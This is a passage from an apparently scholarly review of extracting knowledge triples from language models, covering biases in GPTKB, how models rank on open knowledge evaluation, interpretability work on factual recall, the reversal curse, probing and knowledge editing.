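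The researchers classified the entities using categories that a language model had generated. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0 percent fell under the humanities, 23.8 percent under the arts and 0.2 percent, or two entities, under science. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4.1 organizes the world around science and technology but mostly knows about other things. A simpler explanation is that "humanities" is the closest available category for people and towns. Two entities in 1,000 can't fairly reflect how much science GPT-4.1 knows.

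The geographical skew is much clearer. Of the recorded nationalities in the harvest, 31.5 percent are American, 12.4 percent British, 3.6 percent Indian and about 1 percent Chinese, although India and China each have nearly 18 percent of the world's population. The audit puts the share of English-speaking countries at almost 44 percent, but this seems to count only Americans and Britons. Adding Canadians and Australians brings it to nearly 50 percent. The United States also has 32 percent of the 63,000 cities and 22 percent of the 73,000 companies. World population is an imperfect comparison because the collection includes many dead people, but the differences are far too large for that to explain them.

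The cause of the skew is less clear. The training text probably contains more about Americans, but the researchers also asked all their questions in English. In the smaller harvests about Babylon, changing the language changed the number of entities more than tenfold. ChatGPT stated that it probably knows more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, and the audit marks this as false because the harvest contains 3.29 times as many Canadian ones. Supporting that verdict would require a harvest in Chinese.

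The audit's conclusion that GPT-4.1 contains knowledge about more women than men has a more serious problem. It is based on GPTKB v1.5, which has 196,000 triples that describe someone as female and 168,000 that describe someone as male, a female-to-male ratio of 1.16, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. The audit attributes the larger number of women to deliberate efforts to reduce bias.

But GPT-4.1 stated a gender for only about 22 percent of the people in the harvest. If the other 78 percent had the same ratio as Wikidata, there would be about one woman for every three men overall:

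$$\frac{0.22\times\frac{1.16}{2.16}+0.78\times\frac{0.2}{1.2}}{0.22\times\frac{1}{2.16}+0.78\times\frac{1}{1.2}}\approx 0.33$$

The 78 percent with no stated gender probably differ from the rest, because writers tend to mention gender when they find it remarkable. The researchers say that GPT-4.1 mentions it only where it is relevant to the context. This would explain why the harvest has about three women for every man among politicians whose gender it states. No parliament has that ratio, but phrases like "first woman to hold the office" are common. The ratio also varies with the kind of entity. It is 1.31 for those that GPT-4.1 labeled "person", 0.88 for those it labeled "human", and 0.68 for fictional characters. Drawing 1,000 people at random and looking up their gender would give a much better estimate of the gender balance than counting the triples.

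### Sensitive information and politics

The researchers looked for sensitive information by searching relation names for terms such as "address", "email" and "income". They found phone numbers for two people, an email address for one and postal addresses for none. They also found a stated net worth for 2,253 people, mostly celebrities. The audit describes GPT-4.1's knowledge as well filtered and virtually free of sensitive content.

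The search suggests that a general request for facts rarely brings out contact details. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 hasn't memorized any, since nobody asked for them, and the researchers say that their analysis offers no formal guarantee of privacy. A search by relation name would also miss an address stored under "livesAt". Whether the harvest is free of sensitive content also depends on what counts as sensitive. It gives the religion of 81,675 people, the ethnicity of 49,799 and the sexual orientation of 4,594. According to the audit, these are mainly people for whom the information is part of their public role, such as bishops and activists. The audit doesn't cover whether the information is correct, which matters to anyone listed with the wrong religion or sexual orientation.

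The audit found no strong evidence of political bias when it counted positive relations, such as awards, and negative ones, such as convictions, for members of the two main American parties. Positive triples were about equally common, at 0.359 per Democrat and 0.361 per Republican. Negative ones were slightly more common for Republicans, at 0.0056 against 0.0042. With 9,452 Republican and 11,781 Democratic membership triples, these rates come to only about 50 negative triples for each party, so chance could easily explain the difference. The method would also miss most of what people mean by political bias, such as which achievements a model lists and which scandals it leaves out.

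### Ranking models by what they list

Triples harvested from one model can't show whether other models share its peculiarities, so Giordano and Razniewski gave 20 models the same task, which they call open knowledge evaluation. They gathered 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia and used a random 500 for most of their tests. Each model received the GPTKB prompt and produced triples about the subjects. Giordano and Razniewski also extracted about 110 reference triples for each subject from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages.

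Precision here is the share of the model's triples that the collected texts support. Recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's list. A separate model, Gemma 4 26B, judged both, and agreed with human judges in 80 percent of 200 test cases. F1, the final score, is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Each figure below is an average over five runs:

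| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.213 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

This is a much better design than comparing separate harvests, because every model is tested on the same subjects and scored by the same judge. Scores typically varied by only about 0.01 between runs. Among the ten models with published sizes, larger ones usually did better, with a correlation of 0.81 between F1 and the logarithm of the number of weights. Recall is only relative, since 20 web pages contained about 41 percent of the information found in 200 pages, but this affects all the models.

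The scores depend on how much a model lists, as well as on what it knows. The clearest evidence comes from Giordano and Razniewski's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. With the same weights, recall rose from 17.2 percent at low effort to 30.6 percent at high effort, and F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.438. Opus returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort, and the average number of triples rose from 11 to 23. Opus came fifth in the main ranking, where it ran at medium effort, but its score at high effort would have put it second.

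Across successive OpenAI models, F1 in a test on 200 subjects rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, but not steadily. GPT-5 scored 0.165, GPT-5.1 scored 0.417, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.234. GPT-5.2 is very unlikely to have known only about half as much as GPT-5.1. It was probably just more cautious, since it had the highest precision of the nine models, 87.7 percent, but a recall of only 13.5 percent.

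The prompt also affects how models compare. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.114 with the GPTKB prompt and 0.198 with LMCRAWL's method, which asks about one relation at a time. For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, the GPTKB prompt worked best. With that prompt and reasoning switched off, the two scored almost the same, at 0.366 and 0.361, although GPT-5.4 led by 0.06 in the main ranking. Such a ranking is useful to someone who plans to harvest triples with the same prompt and settings, but it is weaker evidence about which model has stored more facts.

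Caution does not fully explain low scores. When Giordano and Razniewski asked models about 100 things that do not exist, Llama 4 Scout invented triples for 91 of them and GPT-5.4 for 22. Llama 4 Scout also had low recall on real subjects, and the two results together are hard to explain except by a lack of knowledge.

### Three encyclopedias from one starting point

In Saeed and Razniewski's LLMpedia project, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek model each wrote encyclopedia articles, starting with Vannevar Bush. Each model's later subjects came from links in its own articles. (The main paper identifies the DeepSeek model as V3-0324, while the shorter paper on the website calls it V3.2.) Of all the subjects in the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3 percent appear in all three sets.

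Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models' knowledge differs. They rule out random variation by citing *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, where changing the starting entity had no more effect than repeating a run. But repeated runs in that study already differed a great deal, and two runs of one model on Babylon shared only half of their entities. If three such runs overlapped independently, about 14 percent of all their entities would appear in all three, and the figure could not exceed 25 percent however they overlapped. The 7.3 percent is far less dramatic when compared with a figure in that range.

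Even that comparison may be too generous, because the Babylon runs ended by themselves, while the three encyclopedias are the beginnings of much larger searches. An early difference in links can lead two searches to different subjects, and both may stop before they reach the subjects they would have shared. For example, all three models wrote about the Association for Computational Linguistics and gave its founding year as 1962. GPT-5-mini's search reached that article through an educational research association, DeepSeek's through a federation of computing societies, and Llama's through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. DeepSeek's run ended before the program had followed any links from the article. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a page of this kind marks where the search stopped, not where the model's knowledge ends. The comparison still lacks a control in which one model writes 120,000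 articles three times.

The project's comparison on shared subjects is more informative. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from 1,000 articles on subjects that all three models had chosen, and from another 1,000 per model drawn independently. These are the shares of claims that Wikipedia supported, for subjects with a Wikipedia page:

| Model | Shared subjects | Independent subjects |
|---|---|---|
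| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 64.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between GPT-5-mini and Llama is 9.5 points on shared subjects and 14.1 on independent ones. About a third of the 14.1-point gap therefore seems to come from the choice of subjects.

Saeed and Razniewski also tested the effect of instructions by having each model write about a few set topics as a left-leaning, a neutral and a conservative author. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning version used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative one. Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between any two versions by the same model on the same topic. The same model can therefore produce encyclopedias with noticeably different politics and nearly the same accuracy, so a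 slant in a single harvest may come from the prompt rather than the model.

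## How triples relate to the computation inside the model

An extracted triple records an output, and a model can produce that output reliably without containing anything like a triple. If the model stored facts as separate entries with a head, a relation and a tail, its answers should stay consistent when someone reverses a question, combines two facts or changes one of them. Researchers have tested this and traced what happens inside models as they answer. Most of this work uses fairly small models with downloadable weights, because outsiders can't see inside models like GPT-5.1.

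### How a transformer recalls a fact

Modern language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so information accumulates in each token's vector through the layers. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

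Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the vector for the last token of the subject's name picks up many associations with the subject.
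2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. In later layers, the last token's attention draws on the subject's vector and extracts the answer.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* examined what a subject's vector contains by converting it into words as if it came from the final layer. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLPs reduced the share of relevant words by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. The paper also tested when information moves by blocking the last token's attention to other words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35 to 45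 percent, with the strongest effect in earlier layers.

The words decoded from the subject's vector include stray associations, so they can't be read as a list of facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The answers that attention extracted had ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector, so the extraction step plays a large part in selecting the answer. Geva and colleagues warn that converting intermediate vectors into words is only approximate, which may account for some of the stray associations.

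They also found that in 30 percent of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of an attention head (one of the many parallel units that make up attention) directly linked the subject's name to the answer. This is closer to a table entry, but the links are pairs of words with no separate entry for the relation, and they were spread over 150 heads.

The roles of MLPs and attention vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve a single fact. They ran a model on "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and on the same sentence about Bill Gates.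 They then let Merkel's name pass through only some of the layers and filled in the rest from the Gates run. If the model still answered "German", it could retrieve the fact without the skipped layers. In their illustration, sending Merkel's name straight to layer 5 produced "English", but sending it to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserved "German".

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had at least one backup route through other layers. The backup routes were longer and deeper than those the models normally use, and the researchers found them only by interfering with the computation. Still, it is hard to identify any one place in the weights as the triple about Merkel's mother tongue.

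There is also a theoretical reason why a model might not keep its facts apart. A table of $N$ subjects and $R$ relations needs $NR$ entries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can memorize all of them with vectors whose length grows only as $R\log N$. It does so by making each subject's vector the sum of the vectors for its $R$ attributes:

$$\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2+\dots+\mathbf{v}_R$$

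An MLP picks out the attribute that fits the relation in the prompt. Transformers trained on artificial facts learned the same arrangement without being designed to. In this arrangement, all the facts about a subject share one set of numbers, and a triple appears only when a prompt combines the subject with a relation.

Interpretability researchers also draw graphs, but theirs represent computation inside the model. *WASD* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Circuit Tracer replaces parts of a model with more interpretable components trained to approximate them. The tool then draws an attribution graph, which shows how these components influenced each other and the output for one prompt. A knowledge graph has people and places as its nodes and covers millions of prompts, but it does not show how the model produced any of the answers. Attribution graphs are not fully faithful to the model either,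 because the replacement components only approximate the originals.

### Relations as linear maps

If a model handled a relation such as "plays the instrument" as one operation that works for every musician, that operation would be a good counterpart to the relation in a triple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a simple version of this idea. They took the subject's vector $\mathbf{s}$ from a middle layer and tried to calculate the final vector $\mathbf{o}$, from which the model predicts the answer, with a linear map and a constant:

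$$\mathbf{o}\approx\beta W_r\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ describes how small changes in the subject's vector change the final vector. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over eight examples per relation and used $\beta$ to correct for its tendency to underestimate the changes.

The test covered 47 relations, including factual ones, commonsense ones such as the color of a fruit, and stereotypes about the gender of people in certain jobs. For 48 percent of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. It failed badly on others, such as the heads of companies. No linear method tested matched GPT-J more than 6 percent of the time on that relation, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives. The map tended to do worst when the answers were people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible answers.

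The map could have matched the answers without playing any part in how GPT-J produces them. To check, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, they calculated how his vector would have to change:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s}=W_r^{-1}(\mathbf{o}_{\text{guitar}}-\mathbf{o}_{\text{trumpet}})$$

Such changes usually worked for relations where the map was accurate, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two measures. So for each of roughly half the relations, GPT-J seems to use something like a single operation. This test is fairly generous because it covers only facts that GPT-J got right and only the first token of each answer. Each of the other relations may also have a common operation, but a nonlinear one. A knowledge base stores a musician's instrument and a company's chief executive in the same format, so its readers can't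 tell that GPT-J retrieves them differently.

The maps can also reveal a fact that a prompt has suppressed. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. GPT-J's top answer was correct only 2 percent of the time, although it would have answered correctly without the distraction. Applying the map for each relation to the vector for the subject, such as the "capital city" map to the vector for England, gave the correct answer 54 percent of the time. This supports a mild interpretation of the experiments in which a misleading word made BERT give the wrong birthplace, Kiev, for someone, namely that the stored fact may survive even when the output changes. If it does, a triple taken from that output describes the prompt's effect and not the stored fact.

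### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". One group of 30 facts put the description before the name, as in this example, and another group of 30 put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For the description-first facts, GPT-3 could supply the name when given the description 96.7 percent of the time, but could supply the description when given the name only 0.1 percent of the time. For the name-first facts, it could supply the description 50 percent of the time, but never the name.

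GPT-3 had not even partly learned the reverse. Given a description from the second group, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. However, models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so this isn't a general inability to reason backwards.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79 percent of them, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the name of a parent it had identified, GPT-4 named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Training to protect people's privacy may explain some of GPT-4's failures, but Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

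They suggest that this happens because a left-to-right model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on a sentence that starts with Cruise and ends with Pfeiffer therefore changes what the model associates with Cruise, but does not require it to predict Cruise from Pfeiffer. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which the subject's name brings up the associations.

A knowledge graph misrepresents such a fact because it contains a single edge between Cruise and Pfeiffer, which users can follow from either end. The edge's direction shows who is whose mother, not which name has to be in the prompt for the model to produce the other. Someone who looks up Pfeiffer in the graph will find her son and may assume that the model would name him too. A more accurate record would keep the prompt with each answer and leave the reverse direction blank until someone had tested it.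 The reverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping only the names doesn't always give a valid test.

How much a model struggles with reversal depends a good deal on its training. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at reversal. They argue that adding more ordinary text is not enough to solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words.

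Such remedies don't necessarily give a model one fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two kinds of fill-in-the-blank training on four reversal tests in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Models succeeded only when training had explicitly required them to predict the entity in question, and their internal vectors suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries. A model can therefore pass a reversal test without having learned anything equivalent to an edge.

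Calderon and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 showed that the gap is now much smaller for the strongest models. GPT-5 has probably seen most well-known facts in both orders. The reversal curse should matter more for obscure facts, which a model may have seen in only one order.

### Answers that a model recognizes but does not give

A harvest contains what a model generates, but the model may hold information that favors a different answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions based on Wikidata triples for four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them as right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They defined the model's knowledge of a question as

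$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The value depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, or the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on a separate set of questions to recognize correct answers from the model's internal vectors.

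One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by output probability put the right answer higher in three pairs, asking Gemma to verify each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

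Across the three models, $K$ was 40 percent higher on average with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. A GPTKB-style extraction would contain (Volvo B58, manufacturer, BMW), which matches what Gemma writes but does not reflect everything its internal vectors indicate.

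The result has several possible weaknesses. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, warn that a probe's success may come from what the probe learned instead of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training. But their wrong training examples were sampled at high temperature, which can produce odd answers, so the probe may partly have learned to prefer well-formed names. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that signals of truthfulness inside models differ between skills, so success on these four relations may not extend to others.

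*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes a broader objection. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, and 0.5 is guessing. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89, so the model ranked the conclusions fairly well but answered "YES" too readily. Moving the threshold for a "YES" raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using its internal vectors. For an 8-billion-weight model, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

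This explanation doesn't fit Gekhman and colleagues' result very well. They compare answers to the same question, so a tendency to say "True" too readily would raise all the scores without changing their order. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and mazes, not factual questions. A more serious problem for Gekhman and colleagues is Villuri and colleagues' finding that, when models generate their own answers, ten features of the visible text predict which answers are correct at least as well as probes do. Repeating the Volvo experiment with a classifier given only the text of the question and answers would show how much of the 40 percent depends on the model's internal vectors.

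Even so, asking the models to verify answers always worked better than using the probability of generating them. Asking a different kind of question can therefore recover some of the knowledge missing from a set of extracted triples.

### Changing a fact without changing what follows from it

In a knowledge base, changing one triple changes the result of every query that uses it. If a new prime minister takes office, an editor updates one entry, and a query for the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse then returns the new answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested whether language models behave the same way. They wrote 500 questions of this kind, each requiring four facts on average, checked which of these facts a model lacked, and supplied the missing ones either in the prompt or by fine-tuning (further training). They counted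 an answer only if it was correct and the reasoning contained all the required facts.

| Model | No new facts | Facts added by fine-tuning | Facts added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 10.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | not tested | 70.8% |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference. These scores don't show whether the fine-tuned models could state the new facts by themselves, so some may not have learned them. But when the facts were in the prompt, Qwen-3 could clearly combine them, while Llama mostly couldn't.

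Research on knowledge editing distinguishes learning a fact from using it. Editing methods change a model's weights to replace one triple with another, and the RippleEdits benchmark checks what else changes. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates these checks with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The scores below, from *SUIT* (2025), are for two editing methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 edits.

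| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% |
| A fact about the new answer | Profession of Prince's sibling | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Logical consequences | Whether Prince is now the new person's sibling | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| The subject reached indirectly | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
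| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Mother of Prince | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The edits always worked when the question used another name for Prince and never worked when it described him as the founder of his record label. Geva and colleagues' three steps suggest that this is because the new fact is attached to Prince's name, so the model may not retrieve it in time when the question doesn't name him. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives a theoretical reason as well. To answer a question of $k$ steps without writing out the intermediate ones, a transformer needs either vectors whose length grows roughly as $R^k$, where $R$ is the number of relations, or an MLP as wide as the whole table of facts. With ten relations and three steps, $R^k$ is 1,000. If the model writes out the steps, each one adds very little to the size it needs.

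Edits are an artificial way to add knowledge, so these failures may reveal more about the editing methods than about facts a model learned from thousands of documents. Better methods could also reduce them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports progress by planning changes to related facts along with the edit, but its method can't guarantee that a change will reach facts outside the plan. For now, correcting a false triple in a model may not correct the conclusions the model draws from it.

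A graph built from extracted triples may link a record label to its founder and the founder to a sibling, and software can combine the two links to identify the sibling of the label's founder. The model may give both facts correctly when prompted for each one and still be unable to answer the combined question. Every path through the graph is therefore a prediction about the model that has to be tested separately.

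A correct combined answer also doesn't show that the model has the separate facts. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 8B answered 26.8 percent of the questions correctly without help, but its reasoning contained all the required facts for only 10.3 percent. For instance, a model asked where the current president's spouse was born may start from a former president and still answer correctly because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place.

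### What a triple leaves out

Some omissions are easy to repair. A triple doesn't record how confident the model was, but whoever extracts the triples could ask each question ten times and store the share of matching answers. Feng and colleagues did this for the facts behind their questions and found that the share of correct answers was usually close to 0 or 100 percent. A single answer may therefore lose less information than expected for simple facts, although a model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still abandon it under mild pressure.

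The conditions under which an answer holds are harder to record in a triple. A triple that names the British prime minister needs a date, and Feng and colleagues had to add one to their questions. Dates and places can go into extra fields. But the model's answer may also depend on the language of the prompt, what other speakers have said or which entity the question mentions first, and no list of fields could cover every such influence.

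Triples represent procedures poorly. A triple can record that one command in the programming library pandas has replaced an older one, but knowing the commands isn't enough to write a working program. In Feng and colleagues' coding tasks, when the prompt contained the required facts, OpenAI's o4-mini used all of them 77 percent of the time but produced a working program in only 40.6 percent of cases.

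Triples also leave out a model's goals and tendencies, even when these determine which triples it produces. For example, GPT-5.4's apparent tendency to avoid listing facts about people reduces the number of triples about people, but no triple records the tendency itself. Asking a model about its goals would produce triples such as (model, has goal, helping users), but these would record the model's description of itself, which may not match what it does.

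A triple contains the model's answer but not how the model reached it. The same triple could come from a memorized sentence, a guess based on a surname or a chain of reasoning. The model would answer later questions differently in each case, so the source matters to an auditor even if the triple is true.

### Whether the mechanism matters

Under Giordano and Razniewski's behavioural definition of knowledge, nothing in the research on mechanisms makes their triples wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a model spreads a rumour about a mayor doesn't need to know which layers produce it. The research on mechanisms is also far from a complete alternative, because it covers a small number of relations in a few open models and often explains only a model's correct answers.

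The strongest support for this reply is that researchers showed most of the problems by studying models' answers, not their internal vectors. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the reversal curse by training models on invented facts and questioning them in both directions. Feng and colleagues found the failures to combine facts by asking longer questions. Villuri and colleagues' tests suggest that even some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in output scores. A behavioural account can include all of these findings if it records more than a single answer to one kind of question.

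A triple predicts fairly well what the model will say when someone asks a similar question in the same direction. It is a poor guide to how the model will answer the reversed question or a two-step question, or how an edit will change its answers, so a set of extracted triples is not a general description of the model's behaviour. Studying the mechanism inside the model helps researchers anticipate these failures before anyone thinks to test for them. With commercial models, outsiders have to find them by asking questions.

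## Testing harvested triples in use

Harvested triples can supply facts to other systems or serve as a guide to the model that produced them, and each use needs its own test. The first test is whether another system works better with the triples, and the second is whether they help people predict what the model will answer. A triple that records a model's mistake would make a search engine worse but help someone predict that model's answers.

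### Training a smaller model on GPT-3's triples

The most complete test of triples as a source of facts is *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-3 to write millions of commonsense triples and then trained a much smaller model on them. The triples follow the format of ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements written by people. The head is an everyday event, such as "X starts running". The relation is one of seven, such as the event's effect or what might prevent it, and the tail completes the statement, as in "X gets in shape".

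The largest GPT-3 model wrote 165,000 events from prompts that each contained ten human-written examples. Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, then wrote ten tails for each event and relation, because using the largest model would have cost too much. Removing duplicates left 6.5 million triples, which cost about $6,000 to generate. West and colleagues estimate that the 600,000 comparable human-written triples in ATOMIC cost about $40,000.

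Crowd workers accepted 78.5 percent of GPT-3's triples and 86.8 percent of ATOMIC's. To close the gap, West and colleagues had people label 10,000 of GPT-3's triples and trained a RoBERTa-based filter on most of the labels. The filter caught clumsy events, such as someone having a fire in the bath, and tails that contradict their heads, such as "X cannot find his shirt" leading to "X is wearing a shirt".

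They then trained GPT-2 XL on the triples and had it complete 1,000 new heads and relations from ATOMIC:

| Training triples | Number | Triples accepted | Trained model's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

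GPT-3 itself scored 73.3 percent on this test, and GPT-2 XL scored 45.1 percent without the training. Training on the triples clearly helped, and with the strict filter it helped more than training on the human-written ones. With the moderate filter, the lead over the human-written triples was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

West and colleagues emphasize that their small model beat a teacher 100 times its size, but that ratio refers to the largest GPT-3 model. They generated GPT-3's test answers with the same method as the triples, so the model that lost was apparently the smaller Curie. The test was also narrow. It asked for more triples of the kind in the training data, and crowd workers judged them much as they had judged the examples for the filter. The test doesn't show that the triples would improve a chatbot or a search engine.

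The strict filter was also wasteful. About 5.1 million of the original triples were acceptable by the workers' standard, and only 2.4 million of those remained. Two thirds of what the filter removed was therefore acceptable. This hardly matters for training, since the smaller collection worked better, but it matters a great deal to anyone studying GPT-3. If $P(x\mid p)$ is the probability that GPT-3 writes triple $x$ in response to prompt $p$, the filtered collection follows

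$$P_{\text{filtered}}(x)\propto P(x\mid p)\,A(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the filter accepts the triple and 0 if it doesn't. An error that GPT-3 makes every time disappears if the filter recognizes it. The trained model's success is itself a sign of how far it had moved from GPT-3. Workers accepted 87.5 percent of its answers and 73.3 percent of GPT-3's, so the two must have differed on at least 14 percent of the questions.

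### Letting a model check its own triples

A filter trained on human labels needs new labels for each new subject. In *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, Parović, Li and Du (2025) tried to avoid this by having the model check its own output. They built knowledge bases about books and landmarks from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model received a fixed list of entity types, such as books and authors, and relations, such as who wrote what. It named 20 pairs for each relation and filled in the remaining details. Then, over several rounds, it listed ten more books by the same author, from the same publisher and so on.

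For the self-check, the model turned each new list into questions, answered them one at a time, and revised the list. Parović and colleagues then looked up the results in Wikidata:

| Model and subject | Entities, without and with checking | Entities found in Wikidata | Relations matching Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, books | 53,049 → 26,466 | 42.5% → 52.4% | 52.2% → 59.2% |
| Qwen, books | 87,050 → 33,589 | 28.1% → 41.1% | 39.4% → 50.0% |
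| Llama, landmarks | 45,916 → 22,225 | 37.1% → 43.2% | 54.8% → 63.1% |
| Qwen, landmarks | 99,947 → 65,090 | 27.4% → 30.9% | 45.3% → 49.8% |

Checking raised every percentage, but it also removed good entries. The number of Llama's book entities that Wikidata lists fell from about 22,500 to 13,900. The comparison probably also overstates the benefit of the self-check, because accuracy falls as these collections grow and the checked ones were much smaller. Stopping the unchecked search at the same size would have made the comparison fairer.

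Matching against Wikidata also understates accuracy. Parović and colleagues examined 180 unmatched relations from Llama's last round on books and found that 77 were wrong, 65 were right but worded differently, and 38 were right but missing from Wikidata. For example, Llama correctly gave Terry Fallis as the author of *The High Road*, but Wikidata's entry was for Edna O'Brien's novel of the same name.

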